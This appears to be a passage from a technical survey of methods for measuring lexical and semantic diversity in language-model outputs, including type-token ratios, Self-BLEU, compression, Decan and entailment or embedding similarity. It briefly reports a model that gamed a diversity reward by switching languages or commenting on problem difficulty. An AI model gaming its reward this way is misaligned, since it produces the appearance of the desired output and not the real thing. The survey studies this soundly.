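**Truncation**, the simplest option, means cutting every text to the same length and counting the distinct words. *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024) examines a version that takes the extract from the middle of each text. Truncation discards data and assumes that the extract resembles the rest of the text. The choice of extract could matter a lot for model responses, which may begin with a stock introduction and end with a stock summary.

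Bestgen tested the main indices on three collections of learners' texts. The indices that reduce every text to a common length removed the effect of text length, but their scores still depended on which common length the researcher chose, and researchers seldom check this. The choice can even reverse a comparison. Suppose one model draws evenly from 100 words, while another uses the same word half the time and a new word the rest of the time. In a sample of 50 words, the ratio of distinct words to total words is about 0.79 for the first model and 0.52 for the second. In a sample of 500, it is 0.20 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Reporting results at two or three lengths takes little effort and would expose such a reversal.

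### What counts as a word

The count also depends on how the software divides and cleans the text. If it only splits at spaces, it counts "river." and "river" as different words, and the ten answers have 16 distinct words instead of 15.

*Stemming* cuts words down to a common root, so that "steal" and "steals" count as one word. This keeps grammatical variation from raising the count, which matters especially in languages where each word has many forms. But it can also merge words with different meanings, as when a common English stemmer reduces "universe" and "university" to the same root. The ten answers would still have 15 distinct words after stemming, because no rule about word endings connects "thief" with "steals".

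Many researchers remove function words such as "is", "a" and "from". Removing seven of them leaves the ten answers with 8 distinct words out of 23, which raises the ratio only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.35. Also removing "time", because the prompt supplied it, leaves 7 out of 13, or 0.54. Answers 9 and 10 then add one new word each, "steals" and "weaver". That is better than the earlier count of four new words against one, but it still gives a new idea and an old one the same credit.

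Names and numbers need separate counting rules. If a model tells the same story fifty times with a new name for the hero each time, the names alone can add as many as fifty distinct words. Replacing every name with a placeholder removes that effect, but it would also erase the only thing that varied in Smith's tests of random names. With numbers, the ratio of distinct to total words can be misleadingly low, as it is for the lottery tickets that Żatuchin collected. Two hundred tickets contain 1,200 numbers, of which at most 49 can be distinct, so the ratio cannot exceed about 0.04 even if every ticket is different. It makes more sense to count distinct tickets.

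Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so software has to estimate word boundaries before counting. Different segmentation programs can produce different counts from the same text. Davey and colleagues, who compared 13 languages, avoided this problem by using sequences of four characters instead of words. Scores from different languages are still hard to compare, because four characters carry much more meaning in Chinese than in English.

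### Finding the words that distinguish two response sets

Two response sets can have the same number of distinct words but no words in common. A researcher comparing two models or two versions of a prompt will often want to know which words appear more often in one set than in the other.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a method for this using speeches about abortion in the US Senate. They first showed how the obvious methods fail. Subtracting the two parties' rates for each word put "to" and "the" at the top of the lists, because the most common words have the largest chance differences in rate. Dividing the rates ranked rare words too high. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. A word that occurs only a few times can easily appear mostly in one party's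 speeches by chance, and a word that only one party uses has an infinite ratio.

They argue that function words top the list of differences because these words are frequent, so deleting them just moves other frequent words, such as "Senate", up the list. Deleting them would also remove "her", which carries political meaning in that debate.

Their method has three steps. The first is to add a small *prior* count to each word in both sets, as if the researcher had already seen some typical text. The second is to calculate the difference in log-odds. If a word occurs y times among n running words, its prior count is a, and the prior counts of all words add up to a₀, then

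log-odds = ln((y + a) / (n + a₀ − y − a))

and δ is the log-odds in set A minus the log-odds in set B. The third step is to divide δ by its approximate standard error, to get a z-score:

z = δ / √(1 / (y_A + a) + 1 / (y_B + a))

Suppose two response sets each contain 1,000 running words. "Weaver" occurs twice in set A and never in set B, while "river" occurs 60 times in A and 30 times in B. The prior counts are how often each word would occur, on average, in 100 words of typical text on the subject, which is 0.1 times for "weaver" and 4.5 times for "river".

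| Word | Set A | Set B | δ | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weaver | 2 | 0 | 3.05 | 3.24 | 0.94 |
| river | 60 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 3.10 |

The word "weaver" is more distinctive by δ but less distinctive by z-score, because two occurrences are little evidence. The prior makes the ratio for "weaver" finite, and the large standard error then lowers its z-score.

Basing the prior on each word's normal frequency also helps filter out function words. When Monroe and colleagues based their prior on Senate speeches across many topics, "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" dropped out of the twenty most Republican words, and words such as "infant" and "brutal" replaced them.

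The formula treats each occurrence of a word as an independent draw, but words cluster within responses. If a single response uses "loom" twenty times, the word can get a high z-score even though the other 49 responses never mention it. Counting the responses that contain each word, instead of its total occurrences, avoids this problem. With thousands of words to test, some will also pass any threshold by chance, so the highest-scoring words should be checked on a fresh set of responses.

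### Do models use a narrower vocabulary than people?

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies. Almost all of those that measured vocabulary reported less diversity in model text, and only two reported more.

Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) found the opposite in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* They gave 240 people an essay question from an English test, on whether broad knowledge is better than specialising, and asked four OpenAI models the same question thirty times each. All four models had higher moving-average ratios than the people. The human writers' scores hardly varied with education or with whether English was their first language.

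The averages below come from their data, with different forms of a word counted as one. The plain ratio is the average number of distinct words divided by the average length.

| Writer | Running words | Distinct words | Plain ratio | Moving-average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 273.0 | 131.0 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 468.3 | 213.3 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 | 542.6 | 263.3 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
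| GPT-4.5 | 349.9 | 207.2 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| o4-mini | 501.3 | 313.5 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

GPT-3.5's plain ratio is slightly lower than the human one, but its moving-average ratio is clearly higher, because its essays were over 70% longer. In the survey, 25 of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, and any that compared plain ratios for texts of different lengths could have found a narrower vocabulary because of length alone. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Hindi, where most models used more distinct words than people but had lower ratios, which is possible only if the model texts were longer.

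The two newest models that Kendro and colleagues tested were further above the human level than the two older ones. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) sampled 18 more recent models up to ten times on each of 112 writing tasks, covering emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. Every model had a higher MTLD than the human texts in every category. Some of the human texts were very short, which makes MTLD unreliable, but the gap also appeared in emails, where lengths were similar. The models scored between 107.3 and 149.8 on emails, compared with 101.5 for a collection of real emails from Enron.

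The choice of task and human writers also affects the comparison. Enron employees were not answering the same prompts as the models, and the people Kendro and colleagues recruited received a flat fee, so they may have hurried. Massaro compared a memoir generated by ChatGPT with *The Education of Henry Adams*, a celebrated autobiography. In extracts of about 31,000 words, Adams used 4,666 distinct words and ChatGPT used 2,316. Only 9 of the 44 surveyed studies used more than one prompt, so few can show how much their results depend on the task.

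Massaro also compared two collections of 8 million words each, one written by people and one by various models. The human collection contained 122,758 distinct words and the models' collection contained 46,260, a difference that length cannot explain because the collections are the same size. The models also reused phrases more, with "one of the most" occurring 2,787 times in their collection and 870 times in the human one. If the human texts covered more subjects than the models' prompts did, that would account for part of the gap in distinct words, since new subjects bring new names and technical terms.

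Much of the remaining conflict probably comes from measuring different things. The moving-average ratio and MTLD measure variety within a text, while Massaro's totals also reflect repetition between texts. A model can avoid repeating itself within an essay and still use the same wide vocabulary in every essay. Guo, Shang and Clavel, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, chose a pooled ratio over a moving average because a moving average can miss such repetition. To limit the effect of length, they calculated the ratio on a fixed sample of 40,000 n-grams. But they pooled one response to each of many prompts, so their scores do not measure how much responses to the same prompt vary.

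Kendro and colleagues collected a response set of thirty essays from each model but scored each essay separately, so thirty copies of one essay would have the same average score as the original. To compare the essays with each other, a researcher would have to pool equal amounts of text from each writer or measure the phrases that pairs of essays share, as Self-BLEU does.

Variety within a response can differ greatly from variety across responses. In Roongta and colleagues' data, Mistral Large ranked in the middle for vocabulary variety within a response, but the scores imply that, on an average task, about 92% of its responses began with the same five words.

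## Comparing responses by shared phrases and by compression

Exact match counts two nearly identical responses as different, and a count of distinct words ignores word order. Several measures that fall between exact match and a comparison of meaning give partial credit for shared wording, usually by scoring every pair of responses in the set and averaging the scores.

### Edits, shared words and shared order

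*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters or words that turns one text into another. "Time is a river." is one character edit away from the same sentence without a full stop, and one word edit away from "Time is a thief." Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text puts short and long responses on the same scale from 0 to 1. Edit distance is low when two texts have mostly the same wording in the same order, so it suits short answers with small differences. Two reports with the same paragraphs in a different order can score almost as far apart as unrelated reports.

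*Jaccard similarity* ignores order. It treats each response as a set of words, or of n-grams, and divides the number that both sets contain by the number that at least one contains:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Time is a thief" and "Time is a river" share three of their five distinct words, for a score of 0.6. "Time is a thief" and "Time steals from us all" share only "time", one of eight distinct words, for a score of 0.125. The measure therefore scores a different idea as much more similar than a paraphrase.

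*ROUGE-L*, which researchers first used to compare machine summaries with human ones, is a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Its balanced form divides twice the length of that sequence by the total number of words in both texts. "Time is a river" and "Time flows like a river" share "time … a … river", so the score is 6/9, or 0.67.

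None of these measures handles the ten answers about time well:

| Compared with "Time is a river" | Same idea? | Word edits | Jaccard (words) | Jaccard (two-word sequences) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river that never stops | Yes | 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Time flows like a river | Yes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Time is a thief | No | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Time is a weaver | No | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

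Averaging over many pairs does not help much. Across all 45 pairs of answers, the mean Jaccard similarity for words is 0.51. Pairs with the same idea average 0.66 and other pairs average 0.42, but nearly all of that difference comes from exact copies. Without the copies, pairs with the same idea average 0.44.

Short answers are hard to compare by shared phrases because a stock frame such as "Time is a" makes up most of the text. Longer responses that share many phrases usually share some content too. Comparing sequences of characters can also help match words that differ slightly in form, since "steal" and "steals" share three of their four distinct three-character sequences.

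### Self-BLEU and self-repetition

*BLEU* is a machine translation score. For each length from one to four words, it calculates the share of a text's word sequences that also occur in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. *Self-BLEU* scores each of a model's responses against the others, so a high score means low diversity.

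BLEU uses a geometric mean, so the whole score is zero if any of the shares it combines is zero. "Time is a thief" shares 3/4 of its single words with "Time is a river", 2/3 of its two-word sequences and 1/2 of its three-word sequences, but its only four-word sequence doesn't match, so it scores zero. Many programs replace a zero share with a small value, so two programs can give different scores for the same short responses.

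The *self-repetition score* is based only on longer phrases. *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to find stock phrases in summaries of different texts. One model trained on scientific papers wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 news summaries.

The simplest measure of shared phrases is the percentage of responses that contain a sequence of four or more words also found in another response. For the ten answers about time, this is 70%, because answers 1–5 all contain "time is a river" and answers 7 and 8 both contain "time is a thief".

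Human writers repeat phrases too, at rates that depend on the type of text. Salkar and colleagues found a repeated phrase in 27% of human summaries of Reddit posts, 69% of human summaries in one news collection and 99% of human summaries of scientific papers. BART, an older summarising model, reached 96% on the same news collection. On the scientific papers it reached 99%, but the human rate there was already too close to 100% for the score to show whether the model repeated more.

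The share also rises with the number of responses, because each response can match more others. It averages 24% for two responses drawn from the ten. Salkar and colleagues divide by the number of responses to compare collections of different sizes, but this does not remove the effect.

A second version scores each response by how widely its phrases recur. If Nᵢ is the number of other responses that contain its i-th four-word sequence, then

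self-repetition = log(N₁ + N₂ + … + 1)

The score for the whole set is the average of the individual responses' scores. Each "Time is a river" response scores ln 5, or 1.61, and the ten responses average 0.94. The logarithm stops one very common phrase from dominating the score, but a longer response still has more terms in its sum.

### Compression

A file compressor saves space by describing repeated material more briefly. The widely used program gzip, for example, replaces a string that it has already met with a short reference to the earlier copy. A researcher can therefore join all the responses into one file, compress it and calculate

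compression ratio = original size / compressed size

If fifty responses take up 50,000 bytes and compress to 20,000, the compression ratio is 2.5. If they are nearly identical and compress to 2,000, the ratio is 25.

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) proposed this ratio as a fast general measure of repetition in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*. Their text defines it as compressed size over original size, but their formula is original size over compressed size, as above. They evidently used the formula, since their published values are all above 1, so higher values mean more repetition.

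Repetition within a single response raises the compression ratio, just as repetition between responses does. Ordinary English compresses to less than half its size, so a ratio of 2 does not indicate unusual similarity. gzip finds repeated text only within the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 words of English, so it would not detect the similarity between two identical responses longer than that. In a large file, the order of the responses can also affect the result.

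Compression can also detect repeated sentence patterns if software first replaces each word with its part of speech. "Time is a river", "Time is a thief" and "Time is a weaver" all become noun, verb, article, noun, so they count as exact repeats. Shaib and colleagues used 36 part-of-speech tags. Because there are so few tags, the tag sequences compress much further than the words do, so the compression ratios for tags and words are not comparable.

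### A comparison on news summaries

To see which scores are worth reporting, Shaib and colleagues sampled 500 inputs from two collections of news articles and had six models from 2023 or earlier summarise them. They compared the summaries with three kinds of human text, namely the full articles, their first three sentences and reference summaries by journalists. For the CNN/Daily Mail collection, the results included these:

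| Text | Average words | Compression ratio | Part-of-speech ratio | Self-repetition | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full articles | 452 | 2.62 | 5.54 | 6.22 | 0.003 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 5.50 | 4.28 | 0 |
| Reference summaries | 52 | 2.28 | 5.33 | 3.84 | 0 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 5.94 | 4.94 | 0.002 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 5.62 | 4.69 | 0.036 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 5.68 | 4.16 | 0.001 |
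| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.45 | 5.64 | 4.47 | 0.047 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.45 | 5.61 | 3.61 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 5.46 | 3.91 | 0.001 |

Length accounts for much of this. Longer human texts score as more repetitive on the first three measures. If repeated phrases rose in proportion to length, the self-repetition score for full articles would be about 2.2 higher than the score for reference summaries, and the actual gap is 2.4. Shaib and colleagues conclude that scores for texts of different lengths can't be meaningfully compared. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length.

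They therefore looked for cases where a model's text was shorter than a human text but still more repetitive, since length can't explain those. The part-of-speech ratio gave the most such cases, with five of the six models having more repetitive sentence patterns than the full articles, although the articles were at least three times as long. Self-repetition sometimes showed the reverse, as when FlanT5 scored lower than the reference summaries despite writing more. The paper also reports that the moving-average ratio of distinct words showed no difference between people and models, but in its table four of the six models score lower than the articles.

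The second news collection, XSum, allows a cleaner comparison because FlanT5's summaries and the human reference summaries both averaged 21 words. The compression ratio was 2.67 for the model and 2.28 for people, and the part-of-speech ratio was 6.22 for the model and 5.41 for people. Self-repetition was slightly lower for the model. FlanT5 may have been reusing phrases of fewer than four words, which compression can detect but self-repetition doesn't count.

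Shaib and colleagues also cut every summary of an article to the length of the shortest. On CNN/Daily Mail, all six models still had higher compression ratios than the human-written reference summaries, but the gaps were mostly small (2.29 for GPT-4 and 2.19 for the reference summaries). Llama-2 also replaced StableLM as the most repetitive model. On XSum, GPT-4 and StableBeluga were slightly less repetitive than the reference summaries.

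The compression ratio correlated moderately or strongly with nearly all the other scores based on shared words. Its correlation with Self-BLEU was weak, and self-repetition correlated only moderately with the rest. Shaib and colleagues therefore recommend reporting four scores, always with the length of the texts:

- the compression ratio
- the compression ratio for parts of speech
- self-repetition
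- Self-BLEU

They advise against a similar average based on BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings, because it hardly varied between sources.

The case for Self-BLEU is the weakest of the four. A weak correlation with the other scores could mean that it captures something they don't or that it captures very little. Seven of the nine sources in the table score 0.003 or less, so any correlation depends almost entirely on Mistral and StableBeluga.

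### From many inputs to one prompt

Shaib and colleagues compared outputs for different inputs. Summaries of unrelated articles are unlikely to share phrases because of their content, so any shared phrases probably come from the model's habits. Fifty answers to one prompt will also share names, facts and the prompt's own words because they respond to the same request. The formulas still work on a response set, but a ratio of 2.3 is no longer a reasonable benchmark for normal human writing, and the correlations between scores may change.

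Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, applied the four recommended scores in a setting much closer to repeated sampling. They studied ways of generating training data by having a small Qwen model rewrite the same source article many times. Two of the methods, Rephrase and QA, used a single prompt. SEAL used a generator trained by reinforcement learning, while SPA used seven prompts, and Active Reading had the model invent its own strategies. The averages over five articles were:

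| Method | Compression ratio | Part-of-speech ratio | Self-repetition | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Reading | 4.2 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 0.0010 |
| SPA | 4.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.0010 |
| Rephrase | 5.1 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 0.0014 |
| QA | 9.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 0.0030 |
| SEAL | 19.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 0.0058 |

All four scores rank the five methods in the same order, except for a tie on Self-BLEU. The scores were relatively independent on news summaries but don't seem to be here, though five methods are too few to be sure. If they aren't, one score may be enough to rank sets of responses to a single prompt.

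The Self-BLEU values are also suspiciously low. SEAL's score is below 0.006 on a scale that runs to 1, even though text that compresses to a nineteenth of its size is extremely repetitive and Tang and colleagues observed that many of SEAL's outputs were highly similar. The cause could be the strictness of BLEU or a detail of the software. A researcher can check a Self-BLEU program before relying on it by running it on ten copies of one long response, which should score 1.

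### Predicting each response from the others

Gzip finds repeated strings but misses paraphrases. A language model predicts text much better than gzip does, and prediction is closely related to compression. If a model assigns probability P to a text, an ideal compressor built on that model could store the text in about −log₂ P bits, a quantity called the model's *surprise*.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, use it in a measure named Decan. They take a base model, which is trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and give it the prompt and all the responses in a random order. They measure how poorly it predicts the last response, in bits per byte, and average this over many orders. If the responses are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict.

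Random characters would stay surprising forever, so the score also includes a term for coherence:

Decan = C × aₙ

Here aₙ is the average surprise at the last of n responses, and C is 2⁻ʰ, where h is the average surprise per byte when the model is given each response alone. A higher score means more diversity. If h is 1 bit per byte and aₙ is 0.3, then C is 0.5 and the score is 0.15.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested Decan on sets of five short texts by crowdworkers. Each worker wrote five different continuations of a prompt, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. On the task where Decan did best, a single cut-off score separated the sets of different continuations from the sets of paraphrases with 84.6% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for distinct-n and 89.7% for a method based on sentence embeddings. Decan still reached 78.5% on a subset chosen so that distinct-n would be useless, so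 it must be measuring more than repeated words. These figures may overstate Decan's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers chose its formula after seeing the results on the whole benchmark.

The coherence term doesn't always work. In a test with artificial response sets, scored by a model with 3 billion parameters, a mixture of coherent and incoherent responses scored 0.41, while coherent responses in several formats scored 0.19. The measure was designed to give the coherent, varied responses the highest score.

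They then used Decan on real response sets from OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public versions from each stage of training. They drew ten responses per prompt and cut them to equal lengths. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after training on example answers, 0.286 after training on preferences and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the drop came from training on example answers.

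Decan scores are comparable only if the number of responses and the scoring model stay the same. A score from ten responses tends to be lower than one from five, because the scoring model has more examples to learn from. A larger scoring model may also detect similarities that a smaller one misses.

### Compression and embeddings across 38 models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, provide the largest test of compression on repeated prompts. They gave 38 models 100 of the open-ended prompts from the *Artificial Hivemind* project and sampled 50 responses to each. Instead of joining the responses into one file, they compared them in pairs with the *normalised compression distance*. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

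NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses compress to 500 and 520 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. The distance is (700 − 500) / 520, or 0.38. Identical texts score near 0 and unrelated ones near 1. The distance avoids the main weakness of the simple ratio because repetition within a response already reduces its compressed size when it is compressed alone.

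For each model and prompt, they averaged the distance over 25 separate pairs of responses. They also averaged the distance between the embeddings of the 50 responses, a rough measure of difference in meaning. After averaging each model's results over all the prompts, they found a correlation of 0.85 between the two measures across the 38 models.

Two texts can compress well together just because they use similar characters, such as many digits. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes within each response, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled distance. What remained had a correlation of 0.93 with embedding distance.

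That is impressive for a method that uses no information about meaning, but it applies to averages over 100 prompts. Within a single prompt, the correlation across models averaged 0.73 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it. Even with the overall averages, the unadjusted compression distance and the embedding distance gave different answers about which model varied more for 115 of 703 pairs of models, or 16%. Compression seems good enough to rank models by how much they vary in general, but much less reliable for comparing them on one prompt.

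The adjustment matters when comparing different models. Among models of similar ability, pairs with a larger unadjusted distance were slightly more likely to give the same wrong answers on ten other tests (a partial rank correlation of 0.10), while pairs with a larger adjusted distance were less likely to do so (−0.15).

### Computing costs

Comparing every pair of responses becomes slow for large sets, because N responses form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Fifty responses form only 1,225 pairs, but 50,000 form about 1.25 billion. Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and the other pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours on a collection of about that size, so they left those scores out. Compressing a single file takes time roughly in proportion to its length. Sampling pairs also saves time, and Tieman and Markou used only 25 of the 1,225 possible pairs for each compression average.

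Decan takes a lot of computation even for small sets. With 50 random orders, scoring ten responses takes 60 runs of the base model, 50 on the whole set and 10 on single responses. In the longer runs, part of the computation grows with the square of the responses' combined length.

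## Deciding whether two sentences mean the same

Measures of shared wording can treat equivalent answers as different and opposite answers as similar. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer in different forms, while "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" share a word and mean opposite things. To compare meaning, a researcher needs a rule for deciding whether two responses mean the same thing. The automatic rules in common use all depend on a trained model, so it makes sense to treat each one as a measuring instrument, with inputs, an output, a cost and an error rate that someone has to check.

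Twenty responses form 190 pairs. For a set of that size, the four main kinds of rule compare as follows:

| Rule | What the model reads | What it outputs | Most model runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | The question and two responses, in each order | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | 380 |
| Cosine similarity above a threshold | One response at a time | An embedding | 20 |
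| Classifier trained on human judgements | Two responses | Same or different | 190 |
| Language model as judge | Instructions, the question and two responses | A label from a list the researcher sets | 190 |

### Variety of form and variety of content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether measures of diversity can distinguish varied wording, which they call *form* diversity, from varied substance, or *content* diversity. Crowdworkers wrote some sets of responses with different content and other sets that paraphrased a single response. The instructions asked for varied wording in both, so a measure could reliably tell the two kinds of set apart only by detecting content. Khoriaty and colleagues later tried out Decan on sets of this kind.

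Other crowdworkers rated how diverse each set was. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set it came from:

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

In a second test, Tevet and Berant generated responses at different temperatures and measured how closely each score tracked temperature. Distinct-n correlated with temperature more strongly (0.76 to 0.91) than human ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). They concluded that temperature mostly changes form, which fits the model that kept answering "Zeus" in new phrasings. However, they used GPT-2 and another early model, and some of the high-temperature text was gibberish, which adds new word sequences without adding ideas.

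Human raters gave low diversity ratings to sets of poor-quality responses, so Tevet and Berant had them rate quality first and then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. Rating a whole set at once also worked better than averaging ratings of every pair, and cost a third as much.

Later work mostly supports the distinction. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also found content-based measures more reliable than form-based ones, although its diversity labels came from a model. It also warns that a random collection of sentences scores as diverse on both, so a diversity score means little without a check on quality. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared n-gram measures, embeddings and a model judge on 5,809 sets of ten responses. All three led to the same conclusions about which generation methods gave more diverse output, but agreed less about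 individual sets. The n-gram measures were close to their maximum even for sets that the judge rated 2 or 3 on a five-level scale.

Word-based scores are also easy to exploit. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded during training for distinct four-word sequences on mathematics problems. The model often switched to another language or remarked on the problem's difficulty.

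### Entailment in both directions

One rule is that two answers mean the same if each entails the other. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) applied this rule to sampled answers. Their software first puts the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris".

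An entailment model then takes both texts and outputs "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". Kuhn and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, trained on sentence pairs with entailment labels. The software swaps the two texts, runs the model again, and counts the answers as matching only if the model outputs "entailment" both times. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand, this rule agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

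A researcher can also keep the model's probabilities instead of its labels. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) estimates the chance that texts a and b are equivalent as

P(a ≡ b) = √(P(a entails b) × P(b entails a))

If the probabilities are 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other, the estimate is 0.3, so a low probability in either direction keeps the estimate low.

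The main weakness of requiring each answer to entail the other is that the rule is too strict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the rule separated the answers and the model looked uncertain when it wasn't. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives similar failures in which one answer adds a detail or presents the same information in a different order.

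Hoche and colleagues tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same. Comparing a full sentence with the bare answer "Paris" gave 0.27.

Those results don't necessarily contradict the 92.7% accuracy that Kuhn and colleagues found, because the tests were different. Kuhn and colleagues checked answers their models produced, whereas Hoche and colleagues selected pairs to expose one weakness. A rule can be right about most pairs and still fail on one common kind. Hoche and colleagues' result matters more for studies of models whose answers vary a lot in length.

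Loosening the rule helps with some of these cases. For short claims about people's lives, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That would merge the two BSkyB answers, and "Time is a river" with "Time is a river that never stops". But it could also match "She lives in Europe" with both "She lives in Paris" and "She lives in London", which makes the answers hard to sort into groups.

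### Cosine similarity above a threshold

An encoder model processes each response once to produce an embedding. Two responses count as having the same meaning if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold. This method takes very little compute because the encoder never has to process two responses together.

Two sentences can contradict each other and still have a high cosine similarity. Hoche and colleagues rewrote correct answers so that only the key fact changed, and a general-purpose encoder gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91. Similarity based on the answering model's own internal representations was only slightly lower, at 0.87 for pairs such as "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital."

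*Focus On Facts* (2026) reports an even worse case. One small encoder gave an average similarity score of 0.99 to texts with altered facts and 0.83 to rewrites that kept the facts. A threshold low enough to accept a typical rewrite would also accept a typical altered text. Further training put the averages in the right order, with 0.95 for altered texts and 0.98 for rewrites, but the altered text still scored higher in most individual comparisons.

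Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why this happens. Reversing an instruction usually changes only one or two words, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. In Frias's examples, reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. In 13 of 18 tests comparing close reversals with distant restatements, every reversal scored higher than every restatement.

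Some encoders did respond to differences in meaning, however. Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. On these, the two best of nine encoder set-ups scored the paraphrase higher than the reversal in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. But the best threshold depended heavily on how many words the texts shared, so no single threshold worked well. Frias tested five thresholds used in existing software, from 0.30 to 0.95. The average of the accuracy on matching pairs and the accuracy on non-matching pairs was typically 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

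One working system that Frias tested was designed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction drifted from the original, defined as a cosine similarity below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning. In an instruction about patients with chest tightness, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The test sets were small, with ten pairs of each type in the main experiment, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Sample size is less likely to explain the missed alarms, since none of the 56 changes scored below 0.83.

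These results concern pairs that people chose or wrote to be difficult. On more ordinary responses, embeddings can do about as well as the alternatives. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared three ways of grouping responses (an entailment model, a prompted language model and clustered embeddings) with a person's groupings. The three methods had similar scores, and none was best on every measure.

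### An encoder that reads the question

Hoche and colleagues argue that all these rules do poorly because their developers built them for other tasks. An entailment model learns whether one statement follows from another, and a general encoder learns whether texts are related. Neither learns whether two answers to a particular question state the same fact.

They therefore trained an encoder for that purpose. It reads the question together with one answer, averages its internal representations of the words, and scales the result to length 1 to produce an embedding. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of their embeddings, as before. Including the question lets the encoder give more weight to the part of the answer that addresses the question.

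For training data, they sampled many answers to factual questions from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had another model mark each one right or wrong. They assumed that two correct answers to a question mean the same and that a correct and an incorrect answer differ. This gave them triplets, each with a correct answer, a second correct answer and a wrong one. If s₊ is the similarity of the two correct answers, and s₋ is the similarity of the first to the wrong one, training reduces

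loss = max(0, s₋ − s₊ + 0.2)

If the correct pair has a similarity of 0.8 and the incorrect pair has 0.7, for example, the loss is 0.1. The loss reaches zero once the correct pair's similarity is at least 0.2 higher. The wrong answer responds to the same question, so the encoder can't separate it by topic and has to use the fact itself.

To test the encoder, they measured how well disagreement among 20 sampled answers identified the questions a model got wrong. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. AUROC is 0.5 if the uncertainty scores are random and 1 if every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one.

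Across 18 combinations of models and question sets, the best existing method had a mean AUROC (the share of right-and-wrong pairs in the correct order) of 0.68, and the best method with the new encoder had 0.76. Replacing only the comparison rule improved the result in 120 of 126 comparisons. It also cut the time to compare the answers to one question from over a second to 0.03 or 0.04 seconds.

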